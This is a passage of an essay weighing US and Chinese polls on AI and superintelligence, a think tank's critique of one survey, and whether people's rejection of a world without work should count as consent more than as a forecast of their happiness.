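Blue Rose Research (2026) found a similar gap in an earlier survey of 6,594 people, conducted in March. 69% thought superintelligent AI would be harmful, but 44% were optimistic about the future of AI in general and 41% were pessimistic. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that promotes innovation, accused the firm of leading with the frightening number and playing down the balanced one. It also objected that the survey showed people a political advertisement predicting that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within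 five years, a figure with no credible basis. These criticisms concern the March survey, not the November one. The criticisms of presentation are fair, but ITIF goes too far in dismissing the question about superintelligence as science fiction. People can like the AI they have and not want a much more powerful one, so neither number can be used in place of the other.

Most of this polling comes from the United States, where people are unusually wary of AI. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Those answers concern today's products, so they don't show that Chinese workers would also welcome a world without work. Jacobs found that most people in all four of his countries had strong reasons for working besides money, which suggests that attachment to work is less specific to Americans than distrust of AI is.

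### Can a poll judge a world that nobody has seen?

These polls deserve little weight as forecasts of how people would feel. Nobody who answered has lived in a world without work, and that phrase may have made some of them think of Marienthal and others of a long holiday. The experience-machine studies give another reason for caution, because if people tend to prefer the life they already have, most would reject almost any future that was different enough. People who had grown up without jobs would probably reject spending 42 hours a week on tasks that machines could do at least as firmly as Americans now reject a world without work.

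Asking people after the change would also be unreliable, because those who had adapted might not miss what they had lost, like the grieving father who could no longer grieve. Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who knew both. That suggests letting volunteers live for some years in a town where machines do everything, then asking which life they prefer. But the test would be incomplete, because the volunteers would know that the rest of the world still needed people.

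A poll is better evidence of what people consent to than of what would make them happy. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who refuses, even if her fear of the operation is mistaken. Likewise, the 65% of respondents who reject a world without work give us a strong reason not to impose one on them, even if they might turn out to be happy in it. Their answer doesn't rule out such a world permanently, since people change their minds about new technologies once they have used them. It also doesn't represent the views of the 20% who would welcome such a world, or of anyone outside the United States.

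Letting each person choose would not fully solve this. Anyone who wants leisure could stop working, but the nurse wants patients who need her, and they would need her only if they went without a machine that would look after them better. People who shared her view could found a community that banned such machines, as the builders in the Grasshopper's vision eventually did. The ban would become hard to keep once someone's child fell ill with a disease that machines outside the community could cure.
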